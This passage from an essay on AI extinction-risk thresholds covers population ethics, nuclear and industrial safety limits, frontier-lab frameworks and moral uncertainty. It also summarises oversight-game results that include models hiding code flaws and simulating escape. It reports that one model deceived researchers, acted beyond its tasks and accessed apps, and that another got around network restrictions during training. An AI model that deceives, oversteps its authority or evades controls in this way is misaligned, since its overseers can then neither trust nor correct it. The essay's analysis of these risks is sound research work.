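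Contrary to the objection, his point about inequality favors the gamble with everyone's lives, because if it fails, everyone dies together. That may matter to some extent, but few people would think that a disaster becomes less bad when it also kills the last survivors. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more promising, but whether it applies depends on who is deciding. A government that declines to ban a technology might be said to allow its risks, but a developer who launches a system knowing that it could kill everyone imposes the risk.

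It is also unclear in this comparison what counts as failure. Bostrom thinks that a launch of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might not kill everyone. If only existing people count, the expected number of survivors is then what matters. If possible people count too, it matters more whether the survivors could rebuild or would remain permanently under the AI's control. A launch that killed nobody but left humanity with no worthwhile future might have a p of zero on the first view and 100% on the second.

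### Häggström on preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is surprised that Bostrom leaves out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to thinking about extinction. Bostrom says openly that he is only working out what follows from one perspective, but Häggström calls this a form of deniability. If readers take Bostrom's paper as an argument for building superintelligence quickly, Bostrom can say he never recommended it. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis and postpone the other.

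In online discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately can be useful when ethics is complicated. His paper also states that it does not by itself support any particular policy. But the paper is less careful in its conclusion, which calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if we leave out future generations. If we include them, the patient is humanity, and it is not clear that humanity has a fatal disease.

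Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want for themselves. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks it would be unacceptably paternalistic to take a high chance that everyone dies on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought about it clearly. Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about the average person, but Bostrom's figures don't come from asking people about this choice either. The health-economics studies Bostrom uses for risk aversion concern much smaller changes in the length of life.

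Häggström proposes requiring informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he concedes might be too much, so he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a patient can use an analysis of an operation's risks before deciding whether to have it.

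Consent would address the objection that a few developers are gambling with other people's lives, but it would do less for merely possible people, who cannot vote. A majority of the living could knowingly accept an 18.6% risk in exchange for much longer lives, even though a failed launch would prevent those possible people from ever being born. Whether such a vote is enough depends on whether they count, so requiring consent would not settle that question.

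## Whom do today's safety thresholds count?

Regulators and companies have set many limits on dangerous technologies, although nobody has asked the world's population what risk of extinction it would accept. Every limit depends on a choice about whose deaths matter. Nuclear regulators have made this choice most explicitly.

### The average neighbour of a reactor

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two numerical safety goals. An average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The plant should also add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%. The goals influenced the guidelines for deciding when an existing plant must pay for a safety improvement, though they were never a regulation.

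Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million. This limit is the same whether a thousand people live near the plant or a million. If we applied it to an AI launch that endangered everyone on Earth, a 5 in 10 million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people would just meet the goal, although it implies 4,000 expected deaths a year. The commission also has a goal that risks to society as a whole should be no greater than those of other ways to generate electricity. That goal could take the size of a disaster into account, but it sets no numerical limit.

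British nuclear limits are similar. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". If everyone on Earth faced a 1 in a million risk of death each year from a single cause, 8,000 people would be expected to die each year.

Like the British radiation board's rule, all these limits protect people born long after a plant opens, but they don't require anyone to make sure those people are born.

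### Accident curves extended to eight billion deaths

Some regulators also limit how often accidents of different sizes may happen. They plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N, and draw a line that F must stay below. The line slopes downwards, so larger accidents must be rarer.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this point into a line on which the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

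F = 0.01 / N

The Netherlands has used a steeper line for hazardous industrial sites:

F = 0.001 / N²

Nobody drew either line with human extinction in mind. The table shows the result of extending both to extinction, and then of adding the trillion later people from the running example as though preventing a life were the same as ending one.

| Lives lost | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
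|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| 8 billion, plus a trillion later people | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁷ |

On the British line, F multiplied by N is always 0.01, so the limit allows the same number of expected deaths for accidents of every size. The Dutch line allows fewer expected deaths for larger accidents. At eight billion deaths it is about six times stricter than Kent's collider limit of 10⁻²² a year, even though Kent included 10¹⁷ future lives and the Dutch line includes none. A very low limit is therefore no evidence that the people who set it were considering unborn generations.

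Neither line gives extinction special weight. If a disaster killed everyone instead of 99% of people, the permitted frequency would fall by only 1% on the British line and 2% on the Dutch one. Parfit thought the difference between these outcomes was enormous. Counting later people makes the difference enormous on both lines, provided that the survivors of the smaller disaster would recover and have as many descendants as before. Extinction would then have to be about 127 times rarer than the 99% disaster on the British line and 16,000 times rarer on the Dutch one.

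The possible-person weight, w, matters more on the Dutch line, which is steeper than the British one. At a weight of 0.01, adding the later people makes the British limit for extinction a little over twice as strict and the Dutch limit five times as strict. But a regulator could not present either change as merely extending the curve, because the curve's horizontal axis measures deaths.

### What a statistical life leaves out

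American cost-benefit analysis now routinely uses the method that Posner borrowed for his extinction estimate. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024. The figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not on the value of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

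Analysts multiply this value by the number of deaths a rule would prevent, so killing all eight billion people counts as exactly eight billion times as bad as killing one. At the American value, those deaths would cost about $110 quadrillion, more than 180 times Posner's figure. The calculation adds nothing for the end of humanity beyond the deaths themselves, and it leaves out children who are never conceived.

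Even so, counting only living people can justify very expensive precautions. A policy that reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths among the 340 million people in the United States, a benefit worth about $4.7 trillion. This is a rough upper estimate, since it assumes everyone would pay $13,700 for the reduction, and many could not.

Including the trillion later people at the same value would add $13.7 quadrillion, more than a century of the world's present economic output. The analysis would then justify almost any precaution that worked. But analysts would have to set that value by moral judgement, which the method was partly designed to avoid.

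### Fifty deaths, thousands of deaths, or "severe scale"

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The thresholds published since then are mostly qualitative or based on what a model can do, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as defining catastrophic risks as those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and EU rules, specifies that the harm must come from a single incident. OpenAI sets a much higher threshold of its own in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines "severe harm" as death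 or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Rule or policy | Harm it covers | Is extinction treated as worse? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole, with no number | No separate level, but it matters whether harm can be reversed |
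| OpenAI's own framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Only because expected harm would be larger |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths | Not in the definition |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold at all.

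California's legal threshold of 50 deaths determines which risks a developer must address, and it is low enough to cover extinction along with much smaller disasters. It does not imply that legislators considered all disasters above the threshold equally bad. These definitions don't set a tolerable probability for each size of harm. If a developer accepted some chance of a disaster that killed 50 people, a proportional rule would require extinction to be 160 million times less likely, or 20 billion times less likely if we included the trillion later people. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also reviews the model's capabilities and safeguards and allows a margin for safety, but the framework states no maximum probability.

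The money limits don't show whom the thresholds count either. A threshold of fifty deaths or $1 billion equates to $20 million per death, close to the Department of Transportation's value for a life. OpenAI's thresholds equate to roughly $100 million per death, but nothing suggests that anyone meant them to put a dollar value on a life.

All the numerical definitions count people who are killed or injured, so none counts people who would never be born. The closest wording is in OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which defined catastrophic risk to include "existential risk", a term that philosophers often use for the loss of humanity's future as well as for extinction. The definition of severe harm in the 2025 version does not mention existential risk. That version tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, which include extinction but also many disasters that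 leave most of humanity alive. The research paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* goes further and defines irreversible civilizational collapse partly as the loss of humanity's "long-term potential", even if some people survive, but it proposes no limit on the risk.

The thresholds most relevant to losing control of AI do not mention deaths. One threshold at OpenAI's highest level, "Critical," covers a model that speeds up AI research so much that, for several months in a row, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The company fears that oversight could not keep up. This threshold measures only the speed of research, even though crossing it could endanger everyone.

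### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues including the physicist Max Tegmark, defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name comes from Arthur Compton's reported estimate for the first atomic test, which the paper gives as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives Compton's estimate as one in three million.

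Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the constant before they build superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. PC Gamer reports his own figure as 90%, which roughly matches some of the results in the paper he wrote with Engels and colleagues. They had language models play four games in which one model competes against another supervising it, for instance by hiding a flaw in computer code. They also calculated how well a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger model, would handle a system much stronger than the first supervisor.

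| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of deception | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random wins half the debates, so the first result is less reassuring than it looks. The other results are not direct estimates of the danger either. The researchers acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from escaping, and they leave a realistic estimate of the constant to future work.

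Suppose we had an accurate estimate of the Compton constant, and it was 5%. If losing control would kill everyone immediately, that would be well below the running example's 20% limit if only present people count, but 50 times its 0.1% limit if later people count fully. Even 90% would be below the 97% risk at which, in Bostrom's model, launching now is no better than never launching. We therefore need to know who counts, and what they could gain, before we can say whether a particular value is tolerable.

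We also need to know what would happen after we lost control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, expects that without better alignment we would permanently lose control of superintelligence, and that "most people could die". If some people survived and recovered, later generations might still exist. People could also keep living, perhaps comfortably, and having children under a system they no longer controlled. The same Compton constant could therefore mean no deaths, eight billion deaths, or the loss of every future life.

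Engels and colleagues add a second quantity that does bear on the future. If each test of human control fails with probability p, and tests happen at intervals of τ, then the chance of keeping control for a time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

The control half-life is the time at which this chance falls to 50%. With one test a year, it is 6.6 years if p is 10% and 69 years if p is 1%. For an even chance of keeping control for 40 years, the average remaining life of people alive now, p would have to be below about 1.7%. For an even chance over 10,000 years, long enough for a trillion more people to live if the population stays at its current size, p would have to be below 7 in 100,000. These figures assume that the danger never changes. Engels and colleagues point out that wise policy could also make the tests less frequent.

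### Proposed limits for AI

Published proposals focus more on what form a limit should take, or who should set it, than on what the number should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as lives lost. It scores one company 7% on setting a risk tolerance because the company's framework only implies one.

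*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would let the board of a single project to build artificial general intelligence set the threshold. It cites as a model the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designers show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. If a board copied that frequency for extinction, it would accept 800,000 expected deaths a year. The reactor limit applies to a far smaller harm, because containment usually prevents a meltdown from killing many people. If an average meltdown killed 100 people, the reactor limit would allow 0.01 expected deaths a year, and the matching limit for extinction would be about 10⁻¹² a year, the same as on the extended British line. Adding the trillion later people would lower it to about 10⁻¹⁴.

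Anterola and colleagues want to replace the companies' different wordings with a common measure of expected harm. For each way criminals might misuse AI, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance an attempt succeeds and by the harm it would do. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then adjust the result for how the company releases the model, because a model anyone can download may do more harm than one available only to trusted customers.

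The result of their cyber example depends heavily on the starting figure. They estimate present cybercrime losses at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an AI model increased those losses by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year, five times the $1 billion figure in SB 53. As they point out, though, the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs covers a year. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too limited to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. Their method therefore gives no count of lives for the risks where human extinction is the greatest concern.

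None of these proposals gives a maximum probability of extinction from AI. Several prominent people have publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Researchers call this probability "p(doom)". There is no standard method for estimating it, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may include permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization.

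A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or more than 80 million expected deaths a year. That annual probability is about 100 times the permitted frequency of a reactor meltdown. If Hubinger is roughly right, the risk far exceeds every safety limit in this section, even without counting future people. Someone could still defend taking the risk, but only by appealing to benefits as large as those Bostrom describes, which these limits do not take into account.

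### What OpenAI's release decisions turned on

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decided that stronger safeguards would be enough and released the model that month.

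On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a milder account in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had needed more time to meet its safety standards.

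The first decision depended on a dangerous capability and the safeguards around it, and the second on the model's behaviour. Neither required OpenAI to decide how bad extinction would be, so the company could have made both decisions whatever weight it gave to merely possible people.

That weight would matter if OpenAI had to compare the benefits of releasing a model on time with a small increase in extinction risk. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October had raised the risk by 1 in 10,000. In the running example, present people would together lose 32 million expected years of life. To offset this, the earlier release would have to give each of them about a day and a half of extra life. If later people counted fully, it would have to give each living person about an extra year.

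OpenAI has continued to release models rated Critical when it can restrict who uses them. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The same ability could help criminals, so the decision to release it depended on who would have access.

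In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Developers in other industries use them to show that a risk is below an acceptable level. To do the same for extinction risk, OpenAI would have to state what level it accepts, and its choice would depend partly on whether it counted people who might never be born.

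## How should a rule be set when people disagree about counting?

Anyone who sets a limit on extinction risk will have to do it while people still disagree about whether merely possible people count. One way to compromise is to give them a small weight. In the running example, the trillion later lives contain 250 times as many years as everyone alive stands to lose. A possible-person weight, w, of 0.4%, or 1 in 250, therefore makes the two losses equal, at 320 billion years each. The break-even risk becomes

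80 / (80 + 320 + 320) ≈ 11%

instead of 20%. At a weight of 1% it is about 7%, because extinction then counts as three and a half times as bad as the deaths alone.

If people compromise by giving later people a weight of 0.5, halfway between ignoring them and counting them fully, the break-even risk is 0.2%. That is far closer to the 0.1% for counting them fully than to the 20% for ignoring them.

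### Averaging over moral theories

A small weight can also represent doubt. Imagine a regulator who is 99% confident that only present people count and 1% confident in the total view, which counts all lives fully. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study a method called expected moral value. It multiplies an option's value under each theory by one's credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, then adds the results. If a year of a living person's life has the same value on both theories, w equals the credence in the total view. The regulator's limit is then about 7%, and a credence of 10% would lower it to just under 1%.

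Greaves and Ord apply the method to an action that would certainly make the present generation slightly better off but might prevent all later generations from existing. On the total view, the loss grows without limit as the possible future population grows. The rival theories they consider, which include the average view, variable-value views and two person-affecting views, can favour the action only by an amount that stays below a fixed bound, however large the future. So for any credence in the total view above zero, a large enough future makes the credence-weighted average agree with that view. With 10¹⁷ later lives, a 1% credence in the total view lowers the regulator's limit to one in a million. The limit stays at 10% only if that credence is no higher than five in a hundred million.

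People reason this way about ordinary risks. Greaves and Ord point out that we lock a bicycle even if we think it would probably be safe unlocked, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing the bicycle.

Greaves and Ord set aside actualism and theories that leave some outcomes unranked or rank them in circles, so the result excludes critical-range views and some versions of the asymmetry. They treat critical-level views separately, because the stakes on those views also grow with the population. Under averaging, someone with equal credence in critical levels of 0 and 100 years should use a level of 50. Each 80-year life then counts for 30 years, and the break-even risk is about 0.26%. With 90% credence in the level of 100, the average level is 90, so each later life counts against survival, and launching is better even if it is certain to kill everyone. Averaging therefore favours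 theories whose stakes grow with the population, and these theories need not favour survival.

Averaging across theories also requires us to know how much a unit on one theory is worth on another. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen at level 25. The larger population has 200 more units of total welfare and 25 fewer of average welfare, so someone with equal credence in the total and average views might choose it. But if we measured average welfare in millionths of a unit, the loss would be 25 million and they would choose the smaller one. Comparing units is fairly easy for the regulator, whose two theories count living people the same way, but much harder for theories with less in common.

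### Must the theory with the largest numbers win?

A regulator who is 99% sure that unborn people don't count may object to a limit that depends mostly on the other 1%. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly complain that the field of existential risk handles moral uncertainty with methods that tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other views once the future population is large. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy for readers who take this as a reason to reject averaging. The problem gets worse with more extreme theories. Schell thought that extinction would be an infinite loss, and even a one-in-a-billion credence in his view would lower the break-even risk to zero.

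The simplest alternative is to act on the theory one finds most credible. This stops a theory with little support from determining the answer, but Greaves and Ord object that a person's favourite theory may have a credence of only 10%, in which case the person could choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse. The result also depends on how we divide up the theories. If a regulator has 40% credence in the total view, 30% in presentism and 30% in necessitarianism, the total view is the favourite and the limit is 0.1%. If we treat the other two as versions of one person-affecting view, that view has 60% credence and the limit is about 20%. Presentism and necessitarianism give almost the same answer in the running example, so it is hard to see why separating them should change the limit so much.

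Another option is to cap each theory's influence. Range normalisation does this by making the distance between the best and worst results the same on every theory. In the running example, that distance is 400 billion years if only present people count and 80,400 billion on the total view. Dividing each theory's values by its own distance makes the value of a launch with risk p equal to 0.2 − p on the first theory and about 0.001 − p on the second. If c is the credence in the total view, the two balance when

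p = (1 − c) × 20% + c × 0.1%

The limit is now an average of the two limits, weighted by credence. At a credence of 1%, it is 19.8%. At 50%, it is about 10%, and it would still be about 10% with 10¹⁷ later lives instead of a trillion.

Equalizing the distance between the best and worst results on each view makes the limit depend on results that nobody wants, though it may seem fairer. Suppose someone proposes a third option, under which every later person's life would be as bad as it would otherwise have been good. The proposal roughly doubles the distance between best and worst on the total view, so each year of life counts for about half as much. At a credence of 50%, the limit on the launch rises from 10% to 13%, even if everyone rejects the proposal. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) covers a related method, variance voting, which equalizes the overall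 spread of each theory's values instead of the distance between the extremes.

### A bargain over the launch date

People who hold different views could also bargain. In the timing model based on Bostrom's assumptions, with a starting risk of 20%, people who count only the living would wait eight months to launch, and people for whom possible lives outweigh everything else would wait 29 years. Suppose they will toss a coin between these dates if they can't agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the no-deal result. Here, that means launching after about ten and a half years, at a risk of 6.5%.

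| Plan | Expected remaining life of someone alive now | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after 8 months | 1,121 years | 81% |
| Launch after 29 years | 692 years | 96% |
| Toss a coin between them | 907 years | 89% |
| Launch after 10.6 years | 1,013 years | 92% |

Both sides prefer the deal to the coin toss. The number of future lives makes no difference as long as one side cares only about humanity's chance of survival. Multiplying that side's gains by a trillion multiplies the score of every possible deal by a trillion, so the same date still scores highest. Bargaining therefore avoids the problems of large numbers and of units.

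But the deal depends on what would happen if the parties failed to agree. If the developer will launch after eight months unless everyone agrees to wait, people who count only the living have no reason to accept any further delay, and the bargain gives later people nothing. Bargaining could therefore help unborn generations only if their negotiators had some power to block a launch.

### How many future lives are at stake?

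Except under bargaining and range normalisation, the limit depends heavily on how many people would live later. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century and humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century. Humanity would then last about 1/r centuries on average, so the expected number of later lives is about 10¹⁰ / r. The table applies this to the running example.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected later lives | Break-even risk at full weight | Break-even risk at a weight of 1% |
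|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹¹ | 1% | 17% |
| 1% | 10¹² | 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 0.001% | 0.1% |

A more dangerous world makes a risky launch easier to justify, because there is less future to lose. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of model to challenge people who think that extinction risk is high and therefore that reducing it has enormous value. If we could remove all extinction risk for one century, we would save

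r × 10¹⁰ / r = 10¹⁰ expected lives

which is one century's worth of people, whether the risk was 1% or 10%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that we save is likely to be shorter by the same factor. Ten billion lives are still a great many, but they are far fewer than the 10¹⁷ or more that often appear in arguments for giving extinction priority.

The usual reply is that humanity may be in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk may later fall sharply. If the risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and 0.01% per century after that, humanity has a 73% chance of reaching the safer period and can expect about 7 × 10¹³ later lives. At full weight, the break-even risk is then about 14 in a million, not 1%.

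Thorstad answers that this reply needs evidence that the risk will fall far and fairly soon. If the risk fell only to 1% after three centuries, the break-even risk would be about 0.13%. Yet even weak evidence has a large effect on an expected value. If the fall to 0.01% has a 1% chance of happening, and the risk otherwise stays at 10%, the break-even risk drops from 1% to about 0.12%. Someone who distrusts averaging over moral theories because unlikely theories can dominate the average has the same reason to distrust this result.

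The reply also supports launching if a successful launch would make humanity safer. If the risk would otherwise stay at 10% per century, and success would lower it to 0.01%, someone who counted later people fully could accept a launch with a risk of up to about 99.9%.

### Discounting and the paradox of doom

Many economic analyses give future lives less weight by discounting. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the US office that oversees regulation tells agencies to analyse policies at discount rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, one death now counts as much as about 870 deaths a century from now, or 650 million in three centuries. Two reasons for discounting are that money invested now grows and that people prefer good things sooner, but neither shows that a person born in 2326 matters less than one born today.

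A better reason to discount is that the future may never arrive. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a world in which every person faces a constant yearly risk of death, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, M. A person who cares only about their own life discounts the future at a rate of about m + M, since either event would end it. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants has less reason to discount, because new births can make up for individual deaths, though not for extinction. If the size of the family stays constant, their discount rate is just M.

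Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognize a higher extinction risk become more impatient and so have less incentive to invest in preventing extinction. For example, if the yearly extinction risk, M, rises from 0.1% to 1%, a family line's expected duration falls from 1,000 years to 100. A project that lowers this year's risk by 0.01 percentage points then adds 0.01 years to the family line on average, instead of 0.1.

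The paradox is weaker if prevention can remove more risk when the risk is higher. Eliminating all of this year's extinction risk gains the family one expected year at either level of risk, which is Thorstad's result measured in years. For someone who cares only about their own life and has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from other causes, the gain rises from about 14 days at the lower risk to 104 at the higher. Higher risk can therefore give selfish people a stronger incentive to prevent extinction, if the same money removes the same share of the risk.

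Discounting for extinction risk is also compatible with counting possible people fully, because it adjusts for the chance that they will exist, not for how much they matter if they do. The table of expected later lives already includes this adjustment, so discounting those numbers for extinction risk would count it twice. An extinction risk of 1% per century is only about 0.01% a year, and discounting for it leaves a life a century from now with 99% of its value. Most of a 3% or 7% annual discount rate therefore needs some other justification.

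### Who may choose the weight?

Kent thought that physicists and laboratory managers should not decide how much catastrophic risk the public must bear. He objected that the directors of an experiment could choose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists then applied their personal standards. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, in debates that included experts with no stake in it. Although he counted future lives fully himself, he held that policy should follow the majority view even if it differed from his.

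The majority view is unclear. In the British survey by Schubert and colleagues, the majority changed sides when the question described a very good future, so a government that wanted to follow the majority could get either answer by choosing the wording.

Shulman and Thornley propose that governments rely on the cost-benefit analysis they already use for safety rules. They think the argument from future generations is a poor guide for a democratic government, partly because many people reject its premise and partly because it would require sacrifices so large that voters would remove a government that imposed them. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build refuges whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world.

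Their own argument starts from published estimates of the risk of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. Over a century, they take 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley list measures such as vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research, which they think would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit as follows:

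1. At least five in nine people would die, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.
5. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

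The measures are therefore worth their cost even if people born later don't count. Their benefits are more than 20 times their cost if they reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%.

The least certain number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by saying that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that fit our evidence. On their cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans would still exceed the cost if the measures reduced the risk by 0.08 percentage points, but not if they reduced it by 0.05.

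They also claim that a policy based on costs and benefits would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming importance. That may be true of spending on vaccines and safety research, where people on both sides of the dispute want governments to spend more than they do now. It is less likely to be true of a launch that offers large benefits to the living. In the running example, the limits under the two policies would differ by a factor of 200 even if everyone agreed about vaccines.

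Citizens could narrow the gap if they cared about later generations. Shulman and Thornley accept that governments should pay for measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, to the extent that living people are willing to fund them. The same principle could supply a weight for a go or no-go rule. If people valued the survival of later generations as much as they value a tenth of their own remaining years, extinction would count as a loss of 32 billion more years of life, and the limit would fall from 20% to 18.5%. If there would be a trillion later people, the implied weight on each would be 0.04%.

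Cremer and Kemp are more concerned about values that experts introduce without asking anyone. They argue that much research on existential risk depends on total utilitarianism, strong concern for the far future and the hope that technology will turn humans into something better. Few people share all three. Under an early definition by Bostrom, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life with little technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. An expert using that definition could count a permanent decision not to launch as a catastrophe in itself.

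Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and submitting policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens. For a launch, technical experts could estimate p and the likely effects on people's lives, and citizens could choose w. This would make the moral choice visible, but the separation would not be complete, because someone must still decide whether the simulated minds in Bostrom's largest estimates count as future lives.

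They also argue that democratic control guards against extreme policies, since a varied group of citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects. Like Häggström's proposed vote, democratic control protects the living better than the unborn. An assembly could assign some members to argue for later generations, but the others would first have to agree that those generations have interests to represent.

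### Three rules for one launch

In a variant of the running example, the launch can fail in two ways. It has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of killing one person in ten, after which humanity would recover and have as many descendants as it would have had otherwise. If the launch succeeds, each living person gains ten years of life.

The first rule counts deaths only, measured in the years of life that people lose. In billions of years, present people can expect a net gain of

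0.95 × 80 − 0.03 × 32 − 0.02 × 320 ≈ 69

so the rule allows the launch. The second rule adds a stated weight for later lives. The launch puts 80,000 billion years of those lives at a 2% risk, an expected loss of 1,600 billion, so any weight above about 4.3% forbids it. The third rule applies the deaths-only test and also requires the risk of extinction to be below a separate ceiling, here 0.1%. The launch fails by a factor of 20.

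The table gives the highest extinction risk that each rule would allow, with the chance of the smaller disaster fixed at 3%. The last column replaces the ten extra years with the 1,360 that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could provide.

| Rule | Verdict at 2% | Limit if success adds 10 years | Limit if success adds 1,360 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | Go | 19% | 94% |
| Deaths plus later lives at a weight of 1% | Go | 6.4% | 88% |
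| Deaths plus later lives at a weight of 10% | No go | 0.9% | 55% |
| Deaths only, with a 0.1% ceiling on extinction | No go | 0.1% | 0.1% |

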